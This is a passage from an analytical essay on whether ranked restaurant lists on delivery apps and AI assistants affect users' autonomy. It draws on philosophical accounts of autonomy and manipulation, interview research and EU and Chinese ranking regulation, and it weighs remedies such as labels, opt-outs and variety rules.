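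The assistants were more likely to include a venue if it had many reviews, its own website, published prices or mentions elsewhere on the web. Its star rating made no significant difference to whether they included it, but among the included venues, a higher rating made first place more likely. A good café that nobody has written about is therefore at a disadvantage, and a recommendation that brings in more reviewers could start another feedback loop. The assistants also recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, a mistake that a delivery app with current opening data should usually avoid.

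These figures don't show that assistants leave out more venues than apps do. The questions covered eight kinds of customer, such as families and late-night groups, and many venues may not have suited any of them. A fair comparison would count how many venues appear on the first screen of a map or delivery app for the same requests. The recommendations were also fairly spread out, with the most recommended venue receiving only 1.9% of them, and the four assistants often disagreed. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject, as Pitenin discloses.

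How much a user gains or loses by letting an assistant choose depends on how they would have chosen themselves. Someone who always orders from the top of the feed loses little, and gains if the assistant checks a second app. But someone who enjoys scrolling and sometimes finds a new restaurant in twentieth place loses those discoveries unless the assistant offers unfamiliar options. By asking for five suggestions instead of one, with prices and the names of the platforms searched, users could do part of the comparison themselves without spending much more time.

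## Whether relying on the list reduces a person's autonomy

Personal autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices, for reasons one accepts as one's own. A ranked list, like a friend's suggestion, can influence what someone eats without reducing this capacity. For example, people who see lower-calorie restaurants first tend to order lighter meals, but that doesn't mean they have lost control of the choice. On the best-known philosophical accounts, an autonomous person must act on desires they endorse, have adequate options and be free from manipulation.

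### Acting on desires one endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a burger, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Someone can want a burger and also wish they didn't. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an unwilling addict takes a drug because of a craving he would rather not have. He does what he wants in one sense, but he doesn't identify with the desire he acts on.

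Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, came to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. He thought autonomy describes how a person lives over a long period, not a single act.

Suppose someone plans to eat more vegetables but orders fried chicken from the top of the feed three nights in a row. If they wish they didn't want the chicken, Frankfurt's account implies that these orders are not fully their own. On Dworkin's account, their autonomy depends on whether they can notice the habit and do something about it. A feed that keeps putting chicken first makes that harder, though they can still scroll past it or delete the app.

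Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation systems make such conflicts likely because they learn from what people do, which is a poor guide to what people want to want. Brown writes about social media, where the system can't distinguish between a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds because they like it and one who stops because it is eye-catching, they hate it or their spouse has started talking to them.

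An order is better evidence of what a person likes than a pause because it costs money, but it is still ambiguous. Someone who ordered fried chicken at 11 p.m. may love it, may have found nothing else open, may have been feeding a guest or may have regretted it later. A model trained on orders learns from all four in the same way. Repeat orders make it less likely that the food was for a guest, but they don't rule out regret, since people also repeat habits they regret.

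There is good evidence that phone apps can frustrate second-order desires. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set these limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

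This result may not apply to food delivery, because many people use social media for hours a day but order food only a few times a month. Also, someone who regrets a takeaway may have wanted it before opening the app, in which case the list only made it easier to find.

### Having adequate options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat and sleep, but he has no important choices. Raz also thought that variety matters more than number, since hundreds of identical houses offer less choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

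By this standard, 300 restaurants are a poor selection if 280 of them sell burgers and fried chicken. Ranking can also narrow the variety a person considers. If someone looks at only five restaurants and all five sell burgers, they are unlikely to choose the Korean restaurant in fortieth place, even though it is available.

Raz, however, was concerned with the options a person has over a whole life, and a dinner list is a very small part of those. Most people can also cook, walk to a restaurant or use another app. His condition is more relevant to someone who can't easily cook or leave home and lives where one app lists nearly all the restaurants that deliver. For that person, a merchant left off the list may not be an option at all.

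### Freedom from manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals to a person's judgement and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening and can take it into account. A manipulated person doesn't know, so they act partly on someone else's reasons while believing the reasons are all their own.

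Susser and colleagues give two examples involving a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of the person. This is unkind but not manipulative, because the person can see what the friends are doing. In the second, other friends secretly plan to keep the person sober by sharing articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person is likely to see them. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person agrees that they shouldn't drink. By the same reasoning, a delivery app that secretly moved salads up the list to improve people's diets could be manipulating them.

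Every influence is hidden to some extent, since nobody knows all the causes of their own choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it needn't, because people can easily guess why the warnings are there. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, their reasonable guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

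Asking whether an influence is hidden works well as a test for recommended lists. Users don't need to understand neural networks, but someone who reads "recommended for you" can reasonably assume that the restaurants below were chosen to suit them. If one is listed because it pays a higher commission, the influence is hidden unless the listing is clearly labelled as an advertisement.

Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. Reading a list from the top and stopping at something good enough is hardly a weakness when lunch is cheap and time is short. Both conditions are easier to meet when the influence targets a particular person. Uber has sent drivers messages urging them to keep working until they reach an arbitrary earnings target. Susser and colleagues don't consider these messages manipulative, because drivers can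 see the pressure, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to when a driver's bills were due.

A delivery app could do something similar by promoting expensive comfort food at the hours when a particular user tends to be tired and spend more. There appears to be no published evidence that any platform does this on purpose. A model trained to predict orders could learn the same pattern without anyone intending it, in which case the promotion wouldn't be manipulation under this definition.

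Some philosophers therefore reject the idea that manipulation must be hidden. One rival account defines it as careless influence, where the influencer doesn't care whether the other person ends up with good reasons for what they do. This definition could apply to a company that maximises orders without asking why people place them. It fits recommendation systems better than the hidden-influence account, but it is also much broader, and a bakery that fans the smell of bread into the street might count as manipulative too.

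### Personalised nudging

A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing options or significantly changing their economic incentives. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) uses the term for nudges that software personalises and continually updates. A speed hump is an ordinary nudge, the same for every driver. Google Maps is a hypernudge because it suggests a route to each driver and uses live traffic data to work out a new one if the driver ignores the first.

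A recommended list works in much the same way. It changes in response to the user's behaviour and to trends among all users, and the company can reuse the data for other purposes. Yeung's example is a search engine, where people are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results but rarely go past the first page or two.

Yeung discusses two objections to nudging. One is that a nudge's designer may have illegitimate aims. The other is that a nudge can be deceptive even when its aims are good, because it bypasses people's reasoning. Yeung thinks hypernudges are more troubling than speed humps partly because one change to an algorithm can affect millions of people at once.

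Personalisation doesn't always reduce autonomy. Few drivers would say that Google Maps makes them less autonomous, because they chose the destination and the app only helps them get there. Similarly, a user who searches for "vegetarian under £10" has already chosen what to look for. But on the home feed the user hasn't stated a goal, so the platform has to guess one, and it has a financial interest in what it guesses.

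A platform's financial interest in what people buy doesn't reduce their autonomy on its own. A waiter who recommends the expensive wine has a similar interest, and diners know to allow for it. The ranking that earns a platform the most can also be fairly good for its users. The platform's aims matter to autonomy mainly when users are wrong about them, because users then rely on the list more than they would if they knew its real aims.

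*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) claims more broadly that the recommendation systems behind social media, shopping and entertainment platforms automate a form of rhetoric and tend to undermine people's ownership of their views. This is more plausible for a news feed than for a list of restaurants, which changes few convictions.

### Whether the list shapes the tastes it serves

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, point out that recommendation systems shape users' preferences as well as predict them. The feedback loop could therefore change both what people like and which merchants rank high. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go further and list the power to reshape a person's identity as one way these systems may threaten autonomy.

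There is little evidence that lists change tastes in food. In the MovieLens experiment, recommendations changed how much people expected to like films they hadn't seen, which is a change in their beliefs about the films rather than in their tastes. In Beijing, people ordered more fast food where more was available, but their tastes may have stayed the same.

A change in taste might not reduce a person's autonomy, because parents, neighbours, nearby restaurants and other outside influences shape everyone's tastes. The philosopher John Christman argues that autonomy depends on whether someone would reject a desire if they reflected on how they came to have it. A person who discovered Ethiopian food through a recommended list would probably be glad. They might feel differently about a habit of buying expensive desserts if they learned that the app had promoted desserts because they had high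 margins.

Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A delivery feed full of dessert shops could make someone notice how often they order dessert.

People can draw the wrong conclusion if they don't know why they are seeing something. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she must behave like one, when she is seeing them because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Similarly, dessert shops might be at the top of the feed only because most other kitchens have closed. Telling users that "people like you" order from a restaurant doesn't solve the problem, because they also need to know whether "like you" refers to their past orders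 or their address.

*Beyond Algorethics* (2025) warns that personalisation may subtly undermine independent decisions, and recommends adding variety, unexpected suggestions and some randomness. Meituan's efforts to show novel merchants are a commercial version of this. These efforts would make future orders depend less on past ones, but the platform would still decide what counts as novel.

### The case for relying on the list

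Restaurants have to appear in some order, and no order is neutral. An alphabetical list favours a restaurant called A1 Pizza, and sorting by distance favours restaurants that can afford a central location. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all influence from ranking, but it doesn't justify any particular ranking, since a platform can still choose a bad order or mislead people about how it chose. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish the social circumstances that always influence choices from online manipulation, which targets individuals and has beneficiaries who are easy to identify.

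A stronger argument is that users have limited time. Looking at 1,000 restaurants for ten seconds each would take almost three hours. Suppose a user would be very pleased with 20 of them. If the list is in random order and the user looks at five restaurants, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is about 10%. If they look at 30, it is still about 46%. A good ranking could put several of the 20 on the first screen. That would help the user act on their own tastes, which is part of what autonomy requires.

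People can also delegate a choice autonomously. On Dworkin's view, someone can decide that lunch isn't worth much thought and still be in charge of their life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wanted to choose his own furniture and pictures even though a decorator might do it better, because he wanted his home to reflect his own taste. Some people feel the same way about food and lose something when they let an app decide, while others care about their furniture but not their lunch.

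Delegating a choice is more clearly autonomous if the person decided to delegate it, knows roughly what the other party is trying to achieve and can take the choice back. Recommended lists only partly meet these conditions. The feed appears when the app opens, so many people use it without having decided to, and they may be wrong about what it is designed to do. People who know what to search for can easily take the choice back by searching instead. The same conditions apply to AI assistants, which usually need an explicit request but may show the user fewer alternatives.

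The effect on autonomy also depends on how much people defer to the list. Brown discusses the philosopher Casey Doyle, who objects to people accepting an algorithm's output about their own minds, such as a wristband classifying them as angry. Doyle's argument applies only to pure deference, in which someone accepts the output without weighing it against anything else they know. A diner who looks at the first restaurant on the list, remembers that its rice was cold last time and moves on isn't deferring in this way.

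### What users and practitioners in China said

The interview study by Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University is unusual because the researchers asked people which values they want a delivery platform's recommendations to respect. In April and May 2021, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners from one leading O2O platform in China. The users were aged 20 to 40 and included seven students and five people with technical jobs, such as software engineers. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. Each interview lasted 30 to 75 minutes.

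Chen and colleagues started with values from earlier research and refined them in two focus groups. After the interviews, they kept five values and removed autonomy and controllability because participants had said little about those two.

| Value | Practitioners | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Put accuracy first and measured it by clicks and purchases | Judged it by experience, and many wanted more that was new to them |
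| Privacy | Removed identifying details from data | Ranged from unconcerned to very cautious |
| Transparency | Added short reasons to recommendations | Mostly didn't mind the opacity, and often found the reasons useless or didn't notice them |
| Fairness | Tried to give less popular merchants more exposure | Worried about paying more than others and about paid promotion |
| Trustworthiness | Checked merchants and removed fake reviews | Suspected fake reviews and hidden deals |

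Seven users said that the system wasn't transparent, but eleven, including five of those seven, didn't mind. One of them, a counsellor in his early twenties, said that "the recommendation result cannot affect my major interests" and that he only wanted a list of things he liked. Another user cared about which personal data the system used but not about how the algorithm worked. Practitioners had reasons for keeping the system opaque: simpler models would be less accurate, competitors could copy a published method, and long explanations would tire users.

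Users differed widely in how much they relied on the list's order. Some looked at no more than about five merchants, or spent no more than five minutes, while others compared over 30. One software engineer appears in both groups, presumably because his habits varied. Another user said he picked something near the top when he was busy but browsed much longer when he had time. This is a good example of autonomous delegation, since he decided when the choice was worth his attention.

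Two users distrusted the top places on the list. Five opposed letting merchants bid for promotion, and one said that whenever the app recommended a new shop, he felt the shop must be paying a lot. Others felt stuck with the same choices. One said too much personalisation "only leads me to eat what I have eaten", and another said it "traps me in a boring circle".

### Whether a lack of complaints shows a lack of harm

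Participants rarely mentioned autonomy, but several of their complaints were about it. Being stuck with the same food, for example, is a complaint about the range of options and whether the list reflects what a person wants now. Suspicion of paid places on the list is about hidden influence. Two users also didn't want the platform to use information about their income, and one explained that she was afraid it would deliberately recommend something expensive, which is a fear of targeted manipulation. The interviews suggest that few people use the concept of autonomy when they talk about ordering food, but they give little reason to think that users don't care about it.

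People also can't complain about an influence they don't notice. Most of Trivago's users couldn't have known that the site often highlighted a more expensive offer because of the fee it earned. One user in the Tsinghua study became highly distrustful after learning that advertisers' money might affect the list, so his earlier lack of concern had depended on not knowing this. The study's sample may also understate dissatisfaction, because people who disliked the platform enough to leave it were less likely to take part.

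A lack of complaints isn't evidence of harm either. If critics treated complaints as proof of manipulation and a lack of complaints as proof that the manipulation was well hidden, no user response could count against their view. Users are also the best judges of how much lunch matters to them. The counsellor who accepted the list's opacity said that he didn't care how it worked and that it couldn't affect his major interests. He is the authority on what he cares about, but whether the list can affect his major interests is a factual question, and he could be wrong about it. He also suspected secret deals between the platform and shopkeepers, so he didn't fully trust the recommendations even though he accepted the opacity.

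The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are or whether people outside China share them. Some of the researchers had also worked with practitioners in the industry. Chen and colleagues leave open why autonomy and control matter so much in the research literature but so little to their participants.

### Whether low stakes excuse opacity

Small effects can add up for a single person. If a ranking leads someone to pay 50p more per order, they spend an extra £18 a year at three orders a month, or £130 at five orders a week. A poor list could also harm someone with diabetes who orders dinner every night more than a student who orders noodles twice a month.

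The list's effects on people's choices also add up across people. A ranking change that redirected 1% of Meituan's food-delivery orders would move about 600,000 orders a day from some restaurants to others. This matters a great deal to the restaurants, and it is a reason to let outsiders check the ranking.

A list that has a trivial influence on each of a million people doesn't seriously reduce any one person's autonomy. Its scale gives the platform power over a market, which can be objectionable even if every customer remains free to choose. Repeated use of the list is more relevant to autonomy because it affects the same person each time and could gradually change their habits and which restaurants they know about.

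Milano and colleagues argue that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows. A negligent doctor wrongs a patient even if the patient recovers. An opaque list exposes users to the risk that the platform will start ranking against their interests without their noticing. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can't easily check a doctor's work, while a diner can at least taste the food. It fits better for things a diner can't taste, such as whether the same meal was cheaper elsewhere.

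Low stakes can justify not explaining every detail of the ranking, but they hardly justify letting users believe something false about it, since it takes users almost no effort to read that a merchant has paid for its place. One user, an algorithm researcher, wanted an explanation only when something had gone wrong, so that she could tell whether the system had made a mistake or was pursuing a profit. This makes sense for a bad meal but doesn't work for influences that leave no sign of a problem. Susser and colleagues accept that people may tolerate more influence over shopping than over voting, but still think that some targeting of consumers is unacceptable.

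### What would show a loss of autonomy

Experiments with shuffled feeds show that an item's position influences whether people order it. To show that this influence also reduces autonomy, researchers would need to find out whether people would still accept their choices if they understood what had influenced them.

A platform could test at checkout whether users' choices depend on what they believe about the list. It could tell half of the users who chose a promoted restaurant that the restaurant paid a higher commission for its place, and show the other half a neutral message, with both groups given the same chance to go back. If 10% of the first group and 4% of the second changed their order, the choices of about 6% of these users probably depended on a belief about the list. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because many people might not have read the message.

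To test whether the feed works against desires that people endorse, researchers could ask users on Sunday what they would like to eat more or less of that week. They could then randomly give some users a feed based on those answers and others the usual feed, and ask everyone the day after each order whether they were glad they had placed it. If users with the usual feed regretted more orders, that would suggest it makes it harder for people to act as they want to. The follow-up question matters because what people plan on Sunday isn't necessarily closer to what they really want than what they feel like eating on Friday.

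An effect on tastes would take longer to detect. A platform could give randomly chosen users an unpersonalised feed for a year, then show everyone the same neutral list. Any remaining difference between the groups would show that the feed had changed users' habits, tastes or knowledge of restaurants. That change would count as a loss of autonomy only if people rejected it once they knew its cause.

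Manipulation is hard to prove in an individual case because it requires evidence of both what the platform intended and how the user decided. Susser and colleagues suggest examining the platform's practices instead, by asking whether it tried to hide its influence, exploit people's weaknesses and target individuals. Internal documents and the scoring formula could provide much of this evidence, as they did when an Australian court examined Trivago's algorithm.

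Researchers have rarely measured how recommended lists affect autonomy. Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 articles on how recommendation systems affect people and sorted the results into nine types of outcome, including diversity, inequality and the volume of purchases, but not autonomy. Diversity is perhaps the closest, but it is a poor substitute, because a person may order the same noodles every Friday by choice, or try a new restaurant every week only because it paid to be at the top of the list.

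## Legal duties and user controls over ranking

The European Union and China both regulate ranked lists directly. Their laws mostly require platforms to explain the order, label paid placements and, in some cases, let users turn off personalisation. With few exceptions, platforms can still choose the order.

### What EU law requires

Regulation 2019/1150, the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects merchants. Article 5 requires a platform to describe in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking, and to give reasons for their relative importance. If merchants can pay to influence their position, the platform must also describe how they can do so and how payment affects ranking. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithm or anything that would help merchants manipulate the results. A platform that used the MOHR formula, for example, would have to mention order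 value and repeat orders if they mattered much, but could keep the weights secret. The description is in the merchants' contract, so the rule doesn't change what customers see on the screen.

The European Commission has proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal was still under negotiation in mid-June 2026 (Renaissance Numérique, 2026), so Article 5 still applied then. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal is complicated because the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation. Merchants on larger platforms would keep a similar right to an explanation under the Digital Services Act, but that Act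 exempts small platforms from the duty to provide one.

Authorities have rarely enforced the P2B Regulation. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the regulation as dormant for most of its existence. In November 2025, Italy's communications regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its general terms. Booking.com amended its terms in January 2026 to meet a French regulator's deadline.

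Directive 2019/2161, which member states have had to apply since May 2022, protects consumers who search different merchants' offers using "a keyword, phrase or other input". The platform must explain the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section that users can easily reach from the results, usually through a small link or information icon near the list. The directive also bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher place, so paid results carry a label such as "Sponsored".

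A higher commission can count as a payment for a higher position. If restaurant C agrees to pay 30% instead of 20% in return for a better position, the app has to disclose it. But if C pays 30% only because it is too small to negotiate, and the ranking model favours high margins, it is much less clear that the payment is specifically for a higher position, although the effect on the list is the same.

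The directive focuses on searches, so it does not cover the home feed, which appears before the user has entered anything. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, fills most of this gap. Its definition of a recommendation system includes any automated system that suggests or ranks information, with or without a search. Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement clearly and name the advertiser, including on the home feed. Article 27 requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Article 27 does not require platforms to offer more than one way to sort the list, but if they do, users must be able to switch between the options from the part of the screen where the list appears.

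Article 38 is stricter, but it applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommendation systems must have at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's preferences. The Commission's first list, in April 2023, included Booking.com and Google Maps but no food-delivery app. Booking.com must therefore let users see hotels in an order that ignores their profile, and a list sorted by price arguably meets this requirement already. A delivery app below the threshold can personalise every list it shows.

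### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state would replace the directive that contains the current rules on search results. Traders would have 12 months to comply after the Act entered into force.

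Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader from running a site or app whose interface is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A misleading feed could therefore be unlawful because it kept someone scrolling, even if they bought nothing.

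The proposal is weaker on targeting. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising doesn't include one. An app that promoted expensive comfort food to users when they were tired would be prohibited only if the broader ban on manipulation covered it.

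Technology companies objected to the idea of the Act well before the Commission published it. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that existing EU law already covered these harms. This is partly true for ranked lists, since current law already requires platforms to explain their rankings and label paid places. But it doesn't require most delivery apps to offer an unpersonalised list.

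### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules took effect in March 2022 and cover personalised recommendation, ranking and search filtering, so they apply to every list on a delivery app. The articles most relevant to users, in the translation by DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), are these:

- Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption.
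- Article 16 requires platforms to tell users clearly about their recommendation algorithms and publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms.
- Article 17 requires an option that doesn't target individual characteristics, or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them.
- Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other trading conditions based on consumers' tendencies or habits.

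In the app, these duties take the form of a notice, a switch and a list of tags, usually in the settings. A delivery app can hardly switch off algorithmic recommendation altogether, because the rules define it to include ranking, so the realistic option is a list ranked without personal data. Deleting a tag may have little effect if the ranking model works directly from past orders. Wolt's transformer, for example, has no "likes desserts" tag to remove, but it could still learn this preference from the order history.

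The ban on unfair differential treatment in Article 21 is also narrow. It applies if an app charges a loyal customer 33 yuan for a meal because she rarely compares prices, while others pay 30. It probably doesn't apply if the app puts expensive restaurants at the top of her list but charges everyone the same menu prices, even if she ends up spending more.

Article 14 forbids platforms to manipulate lists or the order of search results, but the Chinese text links this ban to influencing public opinion or evading supervision. The ban may therefore not cover a list that favours restaurants that pay high commissions.

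China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires platforms to let users sort search results in several ways, such as by price or sales. Platforms must also label results as advertisements when merchants have paid to promote them.

### Enforcement against Chinese platforms

In the largest recent case about ranking, China's market regulator found in July 2026 that Trip.com, which had more than half of the country's online hotel-booking market, had abused its position since 2020. According to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026), the regulator called the company's traffic allocation "the central lever". Trip.com gave certain hotels more exposure if they stayed off rival platforms, and required others to charge no more on Trip.com than they did elsewhere.

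*A Costly Trip* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains how Trip.com enforced these terms. Its software detected lower prices on other sites, and hotels that didn't comply could lose their place in the ranking, their deposits or their listing. A user would have seen the hotel lower in the list, with no sign that it had been moved for being cheaper elsewhere.

Trip.com argued that its terms benefited consumers and stopped hotels from using its marketing to attract guests and then offering them lower prices elsewhere. The regulator replied that consumer welfare involves more than short-term prices. It examined the company's algorithmic code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, but couldn't work out which additional bookings came from the exclusive deals, so it didn't confiscate the gains from them.

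Trip.com's total penalty was 5.179 billion yuan (about $770 million), including a fine of 3.521 billion yuan, or 7.5% of its 2025 sales in China, according to China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026). The regulator used competition law, which allows much larger fines than the rules on recommendation algorithms. Unless another law applies, those rules cap fines for breaches such as failing to provide an off switch at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), a negligible amount for a company the size of Meituan.

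Unlike competition law, the platform pricing rules in force since April 2026 do not require proof that a company is dominant. Slaughter and May report that the rules forbid any platform from using ranking demotions or traffic restrictions to force merchants to offer it their lowest price. Fines for serious restrictions on merchants can reach 2 million yuan.

Recent action against delivery platforms has mostly concerned matters other than ranking. In April 2026, the regulator fined seven companies, including Meituan, a combined 3.6 billion yuan for failing to check food businesses' licences, according to Caixin's *China Fines E-Commerce Giants $527 Million for Allowing Unverified Merchants* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued administrative penalty decisions* puts the number of fictitious shops at about 67,000. The case didn't address how the platforms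 ranked merchants, but a fictitious shop in the feed takes a place from a real one. In June, the regulator published draft rules to stop delivery platforms from forcing merchants to join subsidy programmes, according to Yin's *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (2026).

In September 2026, the regulator's Beijing branch also opened an investigation into a Meituan subsidiary and three other companies for suspected unfair competition. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) links the investigation to hotel and travel booking, not food delivery.

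Japanese law also requires designated platforms to tell merchants the main factors that determine search rankings, but the designations cover only online shopping, app stores and digital advertising. A Japanese restaurant chain therefore had to rely on competition law when it sued the restaurant guide Tabelog over an algorithm change that had lowered chain restaurants' ratings. The chain won damages in 2022, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2024.

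### Whether labels and opt-outs change behaviour

A small label can have a large effect even if the order of search results stays the same. In *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024) analysed an experiment with 598,772 users of a website for hiring freelancers. For 27 days, half of the users saw a badge beside certain high-quality services in the results. The other half saw the same results in the same order without badges.

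The badge raised clicks on the endorsed services by 25% and their sales by 40.6%. Services listed near an endorsed one lost clicks and orders, but services further away gained, apparently because the badge improved people's opinion of the whole site. Two-thirds of the additional orders went to services without a badge.

This is good evidence that people notice labels in a list, but it doesn't show how they respond when a label discloses a payment, because freelancers couldn't buy the badge and it reflected well on them. A "Sponsored" label might put people off, reassure them that a merchant can afford to advertise, or make no difference. Sahni and Nair's restaurant-search experiment suggests that an advertisement can be honestly labelled without losing its value. The badge's effect suggests that a platform could badly mislead people by selling a label that looks like an endorsement.

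Explanations on a separate page probably have much less effect than labels. Many of the users interviewed by Chen and colleagues didn't notice the short reasons shown beside recommendations, so few are likely to open a page about ranking parameters. Journalists, merchants and regulators can still use such a page to compare the platform's description with what it does.

No large O2O platform appears to have published how many users switch personalisation off. The number probably depends heavily on whether it is on by default. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered making platforms turn off attention-maximising features unless users asked for them, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting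 consumers opt in. However, people who answer such consultations are unlikely to be typical users, and the question concerned features such as endless scrolling, not personalised restaurant lists.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that companies will do to off switches what they did to cookie banners, which they made so annoying that people blamed the law. Letting users set the switch once, instead of prompting them every time they open the app, would avoid most of this problem.

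If personalisation were off by default, people who never open the settings would, without choosing to, lose the benefits that Donnelly and colleagues found in personalised rankings.

### Why an unpersonalised list is still ranked

When a user switches off personalisation, the app stops using their history to rank restaurants, but it still has to rank them somehow. It can use distance, ratings, average conversion rate or margin. Sponsored placements also remain in the list.

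Suppose the average user in the area likes restaurant A less than this user does and likes C more. The margins are the same as before.

| Restaurant | This user's probability of an order | Average user's probability | Income with personalisation | Income without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.03 | £0.12 | £0.06 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | £0.15 | £0.15 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 | £0.18 | £0.24 |

If the platform ranks by the probability of an order, switching personalisation off changes the list from A, B, C to B, C, A, which moves the user's favourite from first place to last. With the examination rates used earlier (100%, 60% and 30%), this user would place 86 orders per 1,000 visits instead of 99. If the platform ranks by expected income, the list is C, B, A with or without personalisation.

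An opt-out therefore protects privacy and makes it harder to target an individual's weaknesses, but it doesn't make the platform rank in the user's interest. It may also strengthen the feedback loop, because everyone at the same address who opts out could see the same popular restaurants at the top.

### Sort orders chosen by the user

Letting users sort by price, distance, rating or delivery time is the cheapest remedy, since many apps already do it. It works best for people with a clear priority, such as eating within half an hour. The law could also require apps to remember the choice, so that a user who prefers to see the nearest restaurants first doesn't have to select this each time.

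Platforms can reasonably object that simple sorting rules produce worse matches, since the nearest restaurant may be terrible. Merchants also adapt to whatever users sort by. If many users sort by lowest price, a restaurant can cut the price of a meal by £1 and add a £1 packaging charge, so the app would have to sort by the full price at checkout. Sorting by rating increases the reward for fake reviews.

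Some useful ways of sorting restaurants or dishes, such as fewest calories first, need data that platforms lack. Gupta and colleagues report that American rules require chains with at least 20 locations to provide calorie counts, including on online menus, while the rules in England cover businesses with at least 250 employees. These duties fall on restaurants, not platforms. An app that relied on these counts would have little information about independent restaurants and might rank them lower only because their calories were unknown.

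Offering a sort order is also different from making it the default. Bianchi, Lohmann and their colleagues changed the list for everyone in a group, so their results don't show how many people would choose a healthier or greener sort order from several options.

### Guaranteed variety

A rule could reserve some of the first ten places for merchants that the user hasn't seen recently, or limit how many of the ten may sell the same type of food. This would help people who feel stuck with the same choices, and restaurants that the feedback loop has pushed down the list.

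The drawback is that more appealing merchants move down the list. If a rule puts C ahead of B in the original example, the list A, C, B brings 93 orders per 1,000 visits instead of 99, a loss of 6%. A well-designed system such as Meituan's can lose fewer orders by choosing unfamiliar merchants that the user is likely to enjoy, but a legal minimum might require more variety than Meituan found it could add with almost no loss.

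Platforms could also object that regular customers don't want the rule. Someone who wants to reorder last week's curry gains nothing from seeing two extra restaurants above it. An app could keep a separate row for past orders and apply the rule only to the rest of the feed.

A single kitchen can sell the same food under several brand names, so a variety rule that counted names could fill the list with one business. Counting kitchens would be better, as would the limit on repeated listings that Huang and Xie suggested.

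### Limits on sponsored places

A cap could allow, say, one sponsored listing among the first ten. Users would see more merchants ranked by relevance, and the e-commerce experiment that hid sponsored listings suggests that some of them would benefit.

The platform would lose advertising income. In the earlier auction, C paid 60p per click and received 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, so the platform earned £60 from that place. If 1,000 visits bring about 100 orders, the platform would have to raise its fees or commission by about 60p an order to replace the £60, less any extra commission from the restaurant that took C's place. Platforms can also argue that advertising lets new restaurants be seen before they have many orders. This argument is weaker if the platform already gives newcomers some free exposure, as MOHR did.

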